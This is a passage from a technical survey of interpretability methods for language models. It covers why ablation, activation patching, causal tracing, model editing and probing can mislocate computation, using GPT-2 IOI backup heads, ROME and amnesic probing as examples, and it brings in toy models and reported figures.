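### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues use a small construction to prove that tests on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Let q be 1 while the main components are present and 0 once they are gone. Let b be the activity of a backup and n the activity of an unrelated component, both equal to 1 on the prompt. The logits are

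logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w

where w is the list of logit changes that favours the right answer. The unrelated component n does not appear in the formula at all.

In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. The two components then match in three respects:

- Both have an activity of 1.
- Removing either one changes nothing.
- A small change in either one also changes nothing, so the gradient is zero for both.

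Any score that uses only these three facts must give the backup and the unrelated component the same value.

Removing the main components sets q to 0, so the bracket equals b. The backup then supplies all of w, and removing the backup as well eliminates the preference for the right answer. Removing n still has no effect. If w contributes 3 logits of margin, this is the preemption model in another form.

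The proof shows that such a case is possible, but real backups may not be perfectly dormant, and the proof covers only scores built from those three facts. Other evidence from the intact model can reveal a backup. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads attend from the last position to the correct name, as name movers do. Their average attention weight on that name is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. A researcher who knows what the main heads do can therefore look for others that behave like them before removing anything.

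### How well the method finds backups

On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues checked whether each ranking put the eight known backup heads near the top. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
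| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. The best gradient-based method reached an AUC of 0.938 when the researchers also took the difference between its scores in the two conditions. The ranking with an AUC of 0.941 still has errors at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are known backups.

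The result depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those that resembled the name movers in depth, damage caused and how far they shifted the output. Removing those trios instead gave an average AUC of only 0.40. The ranking also separates the backups from other late-layer heads. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11 (counted from zero), and among the heads in those layers alone, the AUC was still 0.909.

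The evidence is weaker beyond this one task. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the score agreed in direction with an independent measure of repair, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads, which copy repeated text, along with ten heads chosen by the score. This always did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.70 across model families. But the best intact-model gradient method averaged 6.86, so the two-condition comparison had no clear advantage.

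Gong and colleagues tested their method mainly on attention heads, and nobody has yet tested it on whole layers. The method also requires a starting set, so it can find what compensates for a component that a researcher already suspects, but it can't find a redundant pair when the researcher suspects neither half.

### Redundancy among heads that copy repeated text

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) tested how far models depend on these heads by showing each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. Wang measured the induction gain, which is the average loss on the first 128 tokens minus the average loss on the repeat. In GPT-2 small it is 12.40, because the model can't predict random tokens but copies them almost perfectly the second time.

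Wang grouped the heads using only the model's weights, by how closely the directions in which one head writes match those from which another reads. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the strongest induction heads. It also contained head 4.11, which attends to the previous token and supplies the induction heads with information they need. Wang then replaced the outputs of different subsets with their averages:

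| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Share of the induction gain lost |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The 24 heads that are neither 4.11 nor induction heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and those 24 heads | 72.9% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% |

Random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, typically cost 1.9%.

Head 4.11 looks almost irrelevant when it is removed alone. Removing it and the 24 other heads one at a time causes drops that add up to 15.4%, but removing them all together causes a drop of 72.9%. The toy models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Since Wang did not freeze the other heads at their outputs in the intact model, the result could come from overdetermination, preemption or both.

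Combining the induction heads with the other 25 gives the opposite result. The separate losses add up to 133.7%, more than the joint loss of 94.7%. We would expect this from components that depend on each other. In Halpern's second version of the forest fire, the lightning and the match are both necessary, which corresponds to y = min(a, b). If both signals are 3, removing either one lowers y by 3, and so does removing both. Wang says that removing the whole group destroys far more than the sum of its parts. That is true if head 4.11 and the other 24 count as separate parts, but not if the 25 heads count as one part.

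The redundancy is more striking in GPT-2 medium. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the gain by only 4.7%, while removing a group of 47 that included them reduced it by 93.4%. Removing the other 42 heads but keeping the five reduced it by 75.4%. Removing the five therefore eliminated 4.7% of the original gain in the intact model, but 18% once the other 42 were gone.

These results show that removing a single component can mislead, but they are not specifically about late layers. The five induction heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 5 to 7 of 12.

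### Losses that accuracy does not show

The second premise, that the result stayed the same, can also be false without the experimenter noticing. Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. If three prompts have margins of 4, 3 and 1, and removing a layer lowers each by 0.9, the model still gets all three right, though its average margin falls by about a third. Removing all eleven IOI heads cut GPT-2 small's average margin in half, yet the model still scored the right name higher on 71% of prompts.

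Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, provides another example from GPT-2 small. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activity vector as a sum of learned features, on the residual stream at layer 9 and the last token position. Many of the features responded to a particular name. They were strongly active when that name was the right answer on the IOI task and weak when it was the repeated name. Munigety then removed the most selective features in growing numbers:

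| Features removed | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Accuracy is 98.4% (one error in 64) after removing either one feature or fifteen, but the loss of margin is more than three times as large when fifteen are removed.

Even the average margin understates the effect, because each feature matters mainly for one name. Removing a single feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on the rest. With 16 equally common names, that is an average loss of only 0.04 across all prompts. A component can therefore be important in a small set of cases and barely change the overall average.

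Munigety concludes that GPT-2 has redundant pathways for the task, but the experiment does not show where they are. The fifteen features account for only 31% of the variance in the layer-9 state, so other features in that state may also encode the name. Later heads can also read the name again from earlier positions. Munigety removed the features from the running state rather than from layer 9's own contribution, so the result does not show how much that layer adds.

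The size of the effect also depended on the wording. When Munigety rephrased the prompts, the features responded nearly as strongly as before, but the average loss from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the feature linked to "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A finding that a component is or isn't needed may therefore not hold for another wording of the same task.

### Why a large drop is weak evidence too

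A large drop doesn't show that a layer is responsible for the result, any more than a small drop shows that it is irrelevant. Removing any step in a chain of necessary steps causes a large drop. On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues found that removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31 and removing the induction heads lowered it by 1.34. Removing the name movers, which write the answer, lowered it by only 0.28, so ranking the three groups by damage would put the name movers last.

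A large drop can also come from the removal itself, if it puts the model into a state that it never meets in normal use. Replacing an output with its average does not always avoid this. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the activities u and v of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which the pair never reaches on any real input. Suppose a later layer works properly only when the pair is at its usual distance of 1 from the centre:

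margin = 3 − 5(1 − u² − v²)

On every real prompt, u² + v² = 1 and the margin is 3. Mean ablation sets both neurons to 0, and the margin falls to −2. The model then gets the answer wrong, even though the pair's position on the circle made no difference to the answer. Replacing the pair's values with those from another prompt would have kept the pair on the circle and the margin at 3.

Random controls help to identify this kind of damage. In Wang's copying experiment, removing a group of 184 heads from GPT-2 large reduced the induction gain by 108.5%, so the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first. The removal also damaged much more than copying, since the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats. That increase means the typical probability of the right token fell to less than a hundredth of its previous value.

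GPT-Neo-125M was even more fragile. Removing its group of 32 heads reduced the gain by 101.3%, but removing 32 random heads from outside the group typically reduced it by 63.5%. Even deleting two random directions from the residual stream reduced it by between 60% and 98%. Without these controls, the 101.3% reduction would have looked like some of the best evidence in the study.

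## Sufficiency: why restoring one layer does not place the computation there

The evidence linking prompt injection to layer 24 of Qwen3-4B comes mainly from restoring the state after that layer. Such an experiment can succeed even if the layer did not produce the restored activity, and restoring a different layer might have worked just as well.

### A restored state includes everything written before it

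Suppose a four-layer model has a margin of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, the attention in layer 2 fetches the answer from an earlier position and adds 3 to the margin at the last position. The other layers add nothing relevant there. An experimenter now runs the corrupted prompt and restores one vector at the last position:

| Layer | Margin after restoring the state | Margin after restoring the layer's own contribution |
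|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

Restoring the state works at any layer from 2 onward, because every later state still contains what layer 2 wrote. Only restoring the layers' individual contributions singles out layer 2. But layer 2 only moved the answer from an earlier position, where layer 1 may have computed it. This experiment did not intervene at that position.

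Restoring the final-layer state at the last position reproduces the clean scores exactly in any model, because the model computes its scores from that vector alone. Restoring the state a few layers earlier doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining heads can still bring in corrupted information from other positions. But the closer the restored state is to the output, the fewer layers remain in which this can happen.

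For Qwen3-4B, successfully restoring z₂₄ therefore shows that a usable signal had reached the last position by layer 24. To show that layer 24 added that signal, an experimenter would have to find either that restoring z₂₃ works much less well or that restoring a₂₄ + m₂₄ alone succeeds.

The two kinds of test gave very different results in GPT-2 small. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, took pairs of IOI prompts that differed only in which name came first, and copied activity at the last position from one prompt into the other. Copying the whole state after layer 8 (counted from zero) removed 123.6% of the margin, so on average the model came to favour the other name. Copying only the activity of that layer's MLP raised the margin by 8%. The state after layer 8 carries the signal about name order, but the signal comes from attention heads in layers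 7 and 8 rather than from the layer 8 MLP.

### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known restoring experiment is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to investigate where a model stores facts. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,000 facts that it knew. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the internal activity.
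2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". On average, this lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.
3. Repeat the noisy run while restoring one saved vector, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Restoring a single state worked well at the last position in the last layers, which Meng and colleagues call "unsurprising", and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At that subject token, restoring the state after layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

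To separate what layers add from what the state already holds, Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. The largest MLP effect, 6.6 points, came from restoring layers 13 to 22, the window centred on layer 17. This result supports a claim about those ten layers together, not about layer 17 alone. Meng and colleagues concluded that information accumulates across the middle MLPs, and conjectured that any one of those layers could store a given fact.

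The window results also show that a step which only passes the answer along can succeed in a restoring test. In Meng and colleagues' account, the MLPs recall the fact and later attention layers copy it to the last position. Restoring a window of ten attention outputs at the last position, centred on layer 32, raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%, compared with 15.0% for the best MLP window.

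### Editing a fact where tracing did not find it

Meng and colleagues checked their conclusion with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer about a given subject, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the middle MLPs store facts.

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing the fact should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, gets right. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, using windows of five layers, and the success of a ROME edit at the same layers. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero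 at most other layers.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both explained 94.8%, so adding the tracing effect barely improved the prediction.

These percentages need some care because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Scores varied so little among those layers that tracing had little to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. But ROME's high success rate can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage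 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, that only some happen to do so, and that an edit at another layer can override what those layers have accumulated. In their view, tracing does find where the activity carries a fact, but this need not be where a change of weights can alter the output. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and from models no larger than 6 billion parameters.

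Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at each location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had chosen the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that those 16 heads worked far better than random sets of 16.

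That advantage mostly disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edits instead of using a fixed recipe. The best edits to the chosen heads were about as effective as training the output weights of all the attention layers, but edits to random sets of 16 heads were often equally effective. They then trained edits for 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of the 24 matched the full training, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. If that sample is representative, about a fifth of the heads in the model could each control truthfulness on their own.

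A trained edit can write a vector that the head never produces on its own, so it is a weaker test of location than activation patching, which inserts activity the model did produce. These results are therefore strongest as evidence against using a successful edit to confirm a location. Patching avoids that problem, but its results still depend on what the rest of the model is doing.

### Restoring and corrupting differ by an interaction

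Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that a component can pass a restoring test and fail a corrupting one. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues later derived the exact difference between the two tests in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026).

Let M be the component under test. Let "the rest" be everything that reaches later layers without passing through M, such as the existing residual stream and the other heads in M's layer. M and the rest can each have their clean or their corrupted values, which gives four possible runs. Write Y(rest, M) for the resulting margin. Then

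restoring effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

corrupting effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

Both formulas switch M between its clean and corrupted values, but they do so against different backgrounds. Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction between M and the rest:

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

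Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the effect of restoring M "pure" because only M differs from the corrupted run. Corrupting M in the clean run measures this pure effect plus the interaction between M and the rest of the model. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the pure effect of M, plus the pure effect of the rest, plus the interaction.

The toy models with two layers A and B show how far apart the tests can be. Each signal is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and B stands for the rest of the model:

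| | a + b | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A clean | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only B clean | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring A (pure effect) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Corrupting A | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the signals from A and B add, restoring A recovers as much of the answer as corrupting A removes. When the output is the maximum of the two signals, restoring A recovers the whole answer, but corrupting A alone does nothing. Restoring B would also recover the whole answer, so the restoration doesn't single out A. When the output is the minimum, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, even though the answer requires A.

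The sign of an interaction caused by redundancy depends on whether the experimenter measures gains or losses. It is negative here because restoring both layers produces a smaller gain than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone. It was positive in the joint ablation of the IOI heads because removing them all produced a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves M's output, how far it moves the rest, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. For example, if y = ab, the interaction is the change in a times the change in b. If both signals fall from 3 to 2, the four runs give 9, 6, 6 and 4, so the pure effect of A is 2 and the interaction is 1. If both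 fall from 3 to 0, the runs give 9, 0, 0 and 0, so the pure effect is 0 and the corruption's entire effect of 9 is interaction.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same tendency in real models. They ranked all the attention heads in a model by each test and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 means identical order:

| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
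|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

In the later-year task, the model continues a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

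Choosing very similar prompts makes the tests agree, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the two names are merely swapped, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave similarly in both runs. With these prompts, none of the four induction heads linked to the task ranks among the top 26 heads. With unrelated names, head 5.5, an induction head, ranks second in the corrupting test.

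### Opposite results for the same heads in GPT-2 small

Five of the heads linked to the IOI task show how large the disagreement can be. The figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt:

| Head | Role | Restoring (pure effect) | Interaction | Corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
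| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring head 9.9 inserts "Mary" into a run whose prompt doesn't contain that name, so the head has a large effect by itself. In the clean run, other heads also promote "Mary", and the heads that suppress the name do so less when 9.9 stops promoting it. Corrupting 9.9 therefore lowers the result by only 0.294. Head 9.6 ranks second of 144 heads in the restoring test but 142nd in the corrupting test, where corrupting it slightly improves the result.

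Head 8.6 has the opposite pattern, ranking first in the corrupting test and 133rd in the restoring test. It steers the name movers away from the repeated name, but the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring this steering can't bring "Mary" back. A researcher who used only the restoring test would keep the heads that write the answer and discard most of the heads that determine which name to write. Several of the heads that write the answer would rank lower if the researcher used only the corrupting test.

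The effects vary widely around these averages. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit (the set that Wang and colleagues linked to the task), the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs exceeds the size of its average.

Groups of heads interact too. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowers the right name's margin by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit is already corrupted, so the sign of their contribution depends on the state of the circuit.

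A head's interaction with the rest of the model also doesn't show which other heads it overlaps with. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are among the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified, and all three have negative interactions, as one would expect if they duplicated the name movers. But corrupting the name movers first changed each head's effect by less than 0.02, so the three did not act as backups in this test.

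Other heads in the group do take over when the name movers are corrupted. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24. These two heads account for 0.86 of the total change of 1.06 across all eight. One reason for the mismatch is that Wang and colleagues chose heads that had a noticeable effect after the name movers were gone, whether or not that effect had grown. They also used mean ablation, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted activity from a corrupted prompt.

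### Flipping an answer by patching but not by deletion

Patching and deletion can disagree even when components don't interact at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for a simplified model in which each component adds its signal to a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. The prompt that supplies the patched signal is the donor, and the prompt being run is the receiver. With each signal measured by how much it adds to the score,

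change from patching = signal on the donor − signal on the receiver

change from deletion = − signal on the receiver

Suppose the score is a + b, where a and b are signals from two components. On the donor prompt both signals are 1, so the score is 2. On the receiver both are −0.5, so the score is −1. Patching either signal into the receiver gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either one from the receiver gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Each component is therefore sufficient under patching, but neither is necessary under deletion. Khemais constructs such cases for any number of components of two or more.

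Deleting a layer's contribution can also change the answer when patching it does not. If a is −2 on both prompts, and b is 3 on the donor and 1 on the receiver, the donor scores 1 and the receiver scores −1. Patching a changes nothing, but deleting it raises the receiver's score to 1 and flips the answer.

Khemais attributes the first pattern to redundancy, but the replacement value matters at least as much. Patching sets the signal to 1, while deletion sets it to 0. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where +1 is the normal signal and −1 is the signal on the other prompt, the patch is at −1 and the deletion is at about +0.33, so the deletion leaves a third of the signal in place. Resample ablation with the donor's activity would be the same operation as the patch, so the disagreement would disappear. A patch that succeeds where a deletion fails therefore isn't by itself evidence that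 a backup took over.

The theorem assumes that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged. Khemais tested the simplified model on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, using 39 ablations. The model's predictions became less accurate as the measured interaction between components grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction of a component's activity instead of the whole vector, because a model may represent a feature along one direction. They can find the direction by training it to change the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction found this way can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

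Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then into an output:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second number + third number = x

In normal use, the third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

We now run the network on x = 1 and patch from a run on x = 5, along the diagonal between the first two numbers. The first number differs between the runs, and the patch spreads that difference equally over the first two. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number, which carries the signal, would give the same output, so the diagonal patch looks like a success even though it leaves that number unchanged.

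Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiment on name order in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that had no connection to later computation. (For the residual stream, they counted only connections to the three name movers.) The table gives the share of the margin that each patch removed:

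| Location | Whole vector | Trained direction | Connected part of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction removed almost half of the margin, but most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. So a trained direction with a clear effect is weak evidence that the MLP had learned anything relevant.

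The residual-stream direction passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues point out that every update at the last position must pass through the residual-stream state, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch. This makes the state safer to patch, but it also means that a successful patch there can't identify the layer that wrote the signal.

Dormant pathways may also explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention on one direction in an MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit could therefore succeed in many MLPs that play no part in recalling the fact, as Hase and colleagues observed.

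In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that such patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information, and that the test for illusions can reject good explanations. They showed that the third number in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues themselves treat as the true carrier, fails the test. With only the connected part of that direction, the patch from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

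That calculation depends on the length of the direction vector. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues left it short. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the true carrier passes. But the diagonal direction then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the test is reliable. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the network's labels are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden numbers would make the diagonal the true carrier.

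Wu and colleagues raised two further objections to the experiments on real models:

- *The effect was too small.* The MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so removing nearly half of the margin through one of them is substantial.
- *The fact experiments trained a direction on a single pair of facts.* Such a direction may learn only to produce one particular answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence patterns.

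Like the other group, Wu and colleagues traced the name-order signal to the attention in layer 8 and found that the layer's MLP carries hardly any of it. They trained a direction at each location and counted how often patching it changed the answer as intended. The success rate was 11% for the state entering layer 8, 48% for the layer's attention output and 69% for the state leaving it. No single head in the layer was enough, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%.

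This comparison comes closer to supporting a single-layer claim, because it covers the state before the layer, the layer's own contribution and the state after it. But layer 7 showed a smaller rise of the same kind, so layer 8 was not the only source. The 48% also comes from a trained direction, so it may depend on a dormant pathway. Patching the whole attention output would show whether it does.

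## Whether information that can be read at a layer is used there

Many single-layer claims start from a probe. A researcher trains one on the state after each layer and finds that it predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, most accurately at layer L. The researcher then deletes the direction the probe relies on, runs the model and argues as follows:

1. The property is most readable at layer L.
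2. Deleting the probe's direction removes the property from the state there.
3. If the model's answers change, the model was using the property at layer L. If they don't change, it wasn't.

Each step can fail, often because the model carries the property in more than one form.

### Choosing the most readable layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by rule of thumb, favouring the middle of the model, or by training a probe at every layer, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes. Probing every layer may not identify a single best one, partly because the residual stream carries each layer's output into all later states. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full state of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, distinguished the study's tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers.

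A simpler probe in the same study used only the state's component along one direction, and it worked well from layer 0 to layer 15. Changing the state along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, where the probe was also perfect, but the probe alone would have narrowed the search for that layer only to the first half of the model.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied tasks in which the right answer at every position is known exactly. In the parity task, the model reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it outputs the number of brackets currently open. In a third task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged. Jiang trained four-layer models on these tasks, including transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, a design that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Jiang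 also fine-tuned pretrained models, mainly Pythia-160M (12 layers) and Mamba-130M (24 layers).

On the bracket task, probes on the small models reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so choosing the "best" one was arbitrary. In the four-layer Mamba, the search selected layer 2 in two training runs and layer 3 in the other two (counting from zero). Deleting the probe's direction removed 12–14% of the model's accuracy above chance at layer 2 but had no effect at layer 3.

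### Deleting one direction and refitting the probe

If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, deleting it turns the state h into

h′ = h − (h·w) w

Suppose a property y is either +1 or −1, and the state contains two copies of it, so h = (y, y). Suppose also that the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The original probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. What happens to the model's margin depends on which copy the later layers use. For y = 1:

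| Margin computed by the later layers | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × first coordinate | 3 | 0 |
| 3 × second coordinate | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 × (first + second coordinate) | 3 | 1.5 |

The property is still readable in all three cases. The fall to 0 therefore doesn't show what the model would do without y, and the unchanged margin doesn't show that the model ignores y.

A probe that weighted both copies equally would avoid the problem, because its direction would be the diagonal, and deleting that direction from (y, y) leaves (0, 0). Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, used a similar two-copy example and tried to train such probes by hiding random parts of the state during training, so that the probe had to learn every copy.

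Tucker and colleagues tested these probes on BERT, a 12-layer model trained to fill in hidden words. After layer 4, the two halves of the state carried an estimated 2.2 and 2.6 nats of information about sentence structure, compared with 2.7 for the whole state, so most of this information was present in both halves. They then changed the states until a probe decoded a different sentence structure from them. For probes of how deeply each word is nested, this had little or no effect on BERT's predictions with ordinary probes but a much larger effect with the new ones.

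To check for leftover copies, Jiang trained a new probe from scratch on the altered states. For the transformer on the bracket task, the new probe scored 1.000 at layer 0, the same as before the deletion. For Mamba on parity, accuracy at layer 3 was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. Jiang repeated this check on 60 small trained models, and in 58 of them the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

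The effect on the models' accuracy varied much more. Deleting the direction removed close to a third of their accuracy above chance on the bracket task, but at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. (An appendix to the paper gives 19% and 32% for two of the parity models, so the exact sizes are uncertain.) A large drop still shows that later computation is sensitive to that direction, since deleting random directions with similar variance barely reduced accuracy. But it doesn't show that the model needs the property in any form, because the property is still present after the deletion.

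### Removing every readable direction

To make a property unreadable, researchers can use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the states.
2. Delete the probe's direction, or directions if the property has several values, from every state.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its directions as well.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

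In the two-copy example, the first round removes one copy and the second round removes the other. The experimenter then deletes all the collected directions w₁ to wₖ while the model runs. If they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the state becomes

h′ = h − (h·w₁) w₁ − … − (h·wₖ) wₖ

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test of whether a model uses a property. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's final states and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Because deleting many directions harms predictions regardless of what those directions contain, they also deleted an equal number of random directions as a control. In the experiment below, the words were visible in the input, and BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

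| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
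| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than always guessing the most common value, which would be right about 59% of the time, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Parts of speech are both readable and important to those predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method deleted nearly the whole state, and random deletion did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a readable property can be unimportant.

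Jiang repeated the test on the pretrained models using INLP, at the first layer where the property became fully readable. The losses below are fractions of the model's accuracy above chance. On parity, where chance is 50%, a loss of 0.71 would lower a model's accuracy from 98% to about 64%.

| Task | Model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss from INLP | Loss from random directions |
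|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

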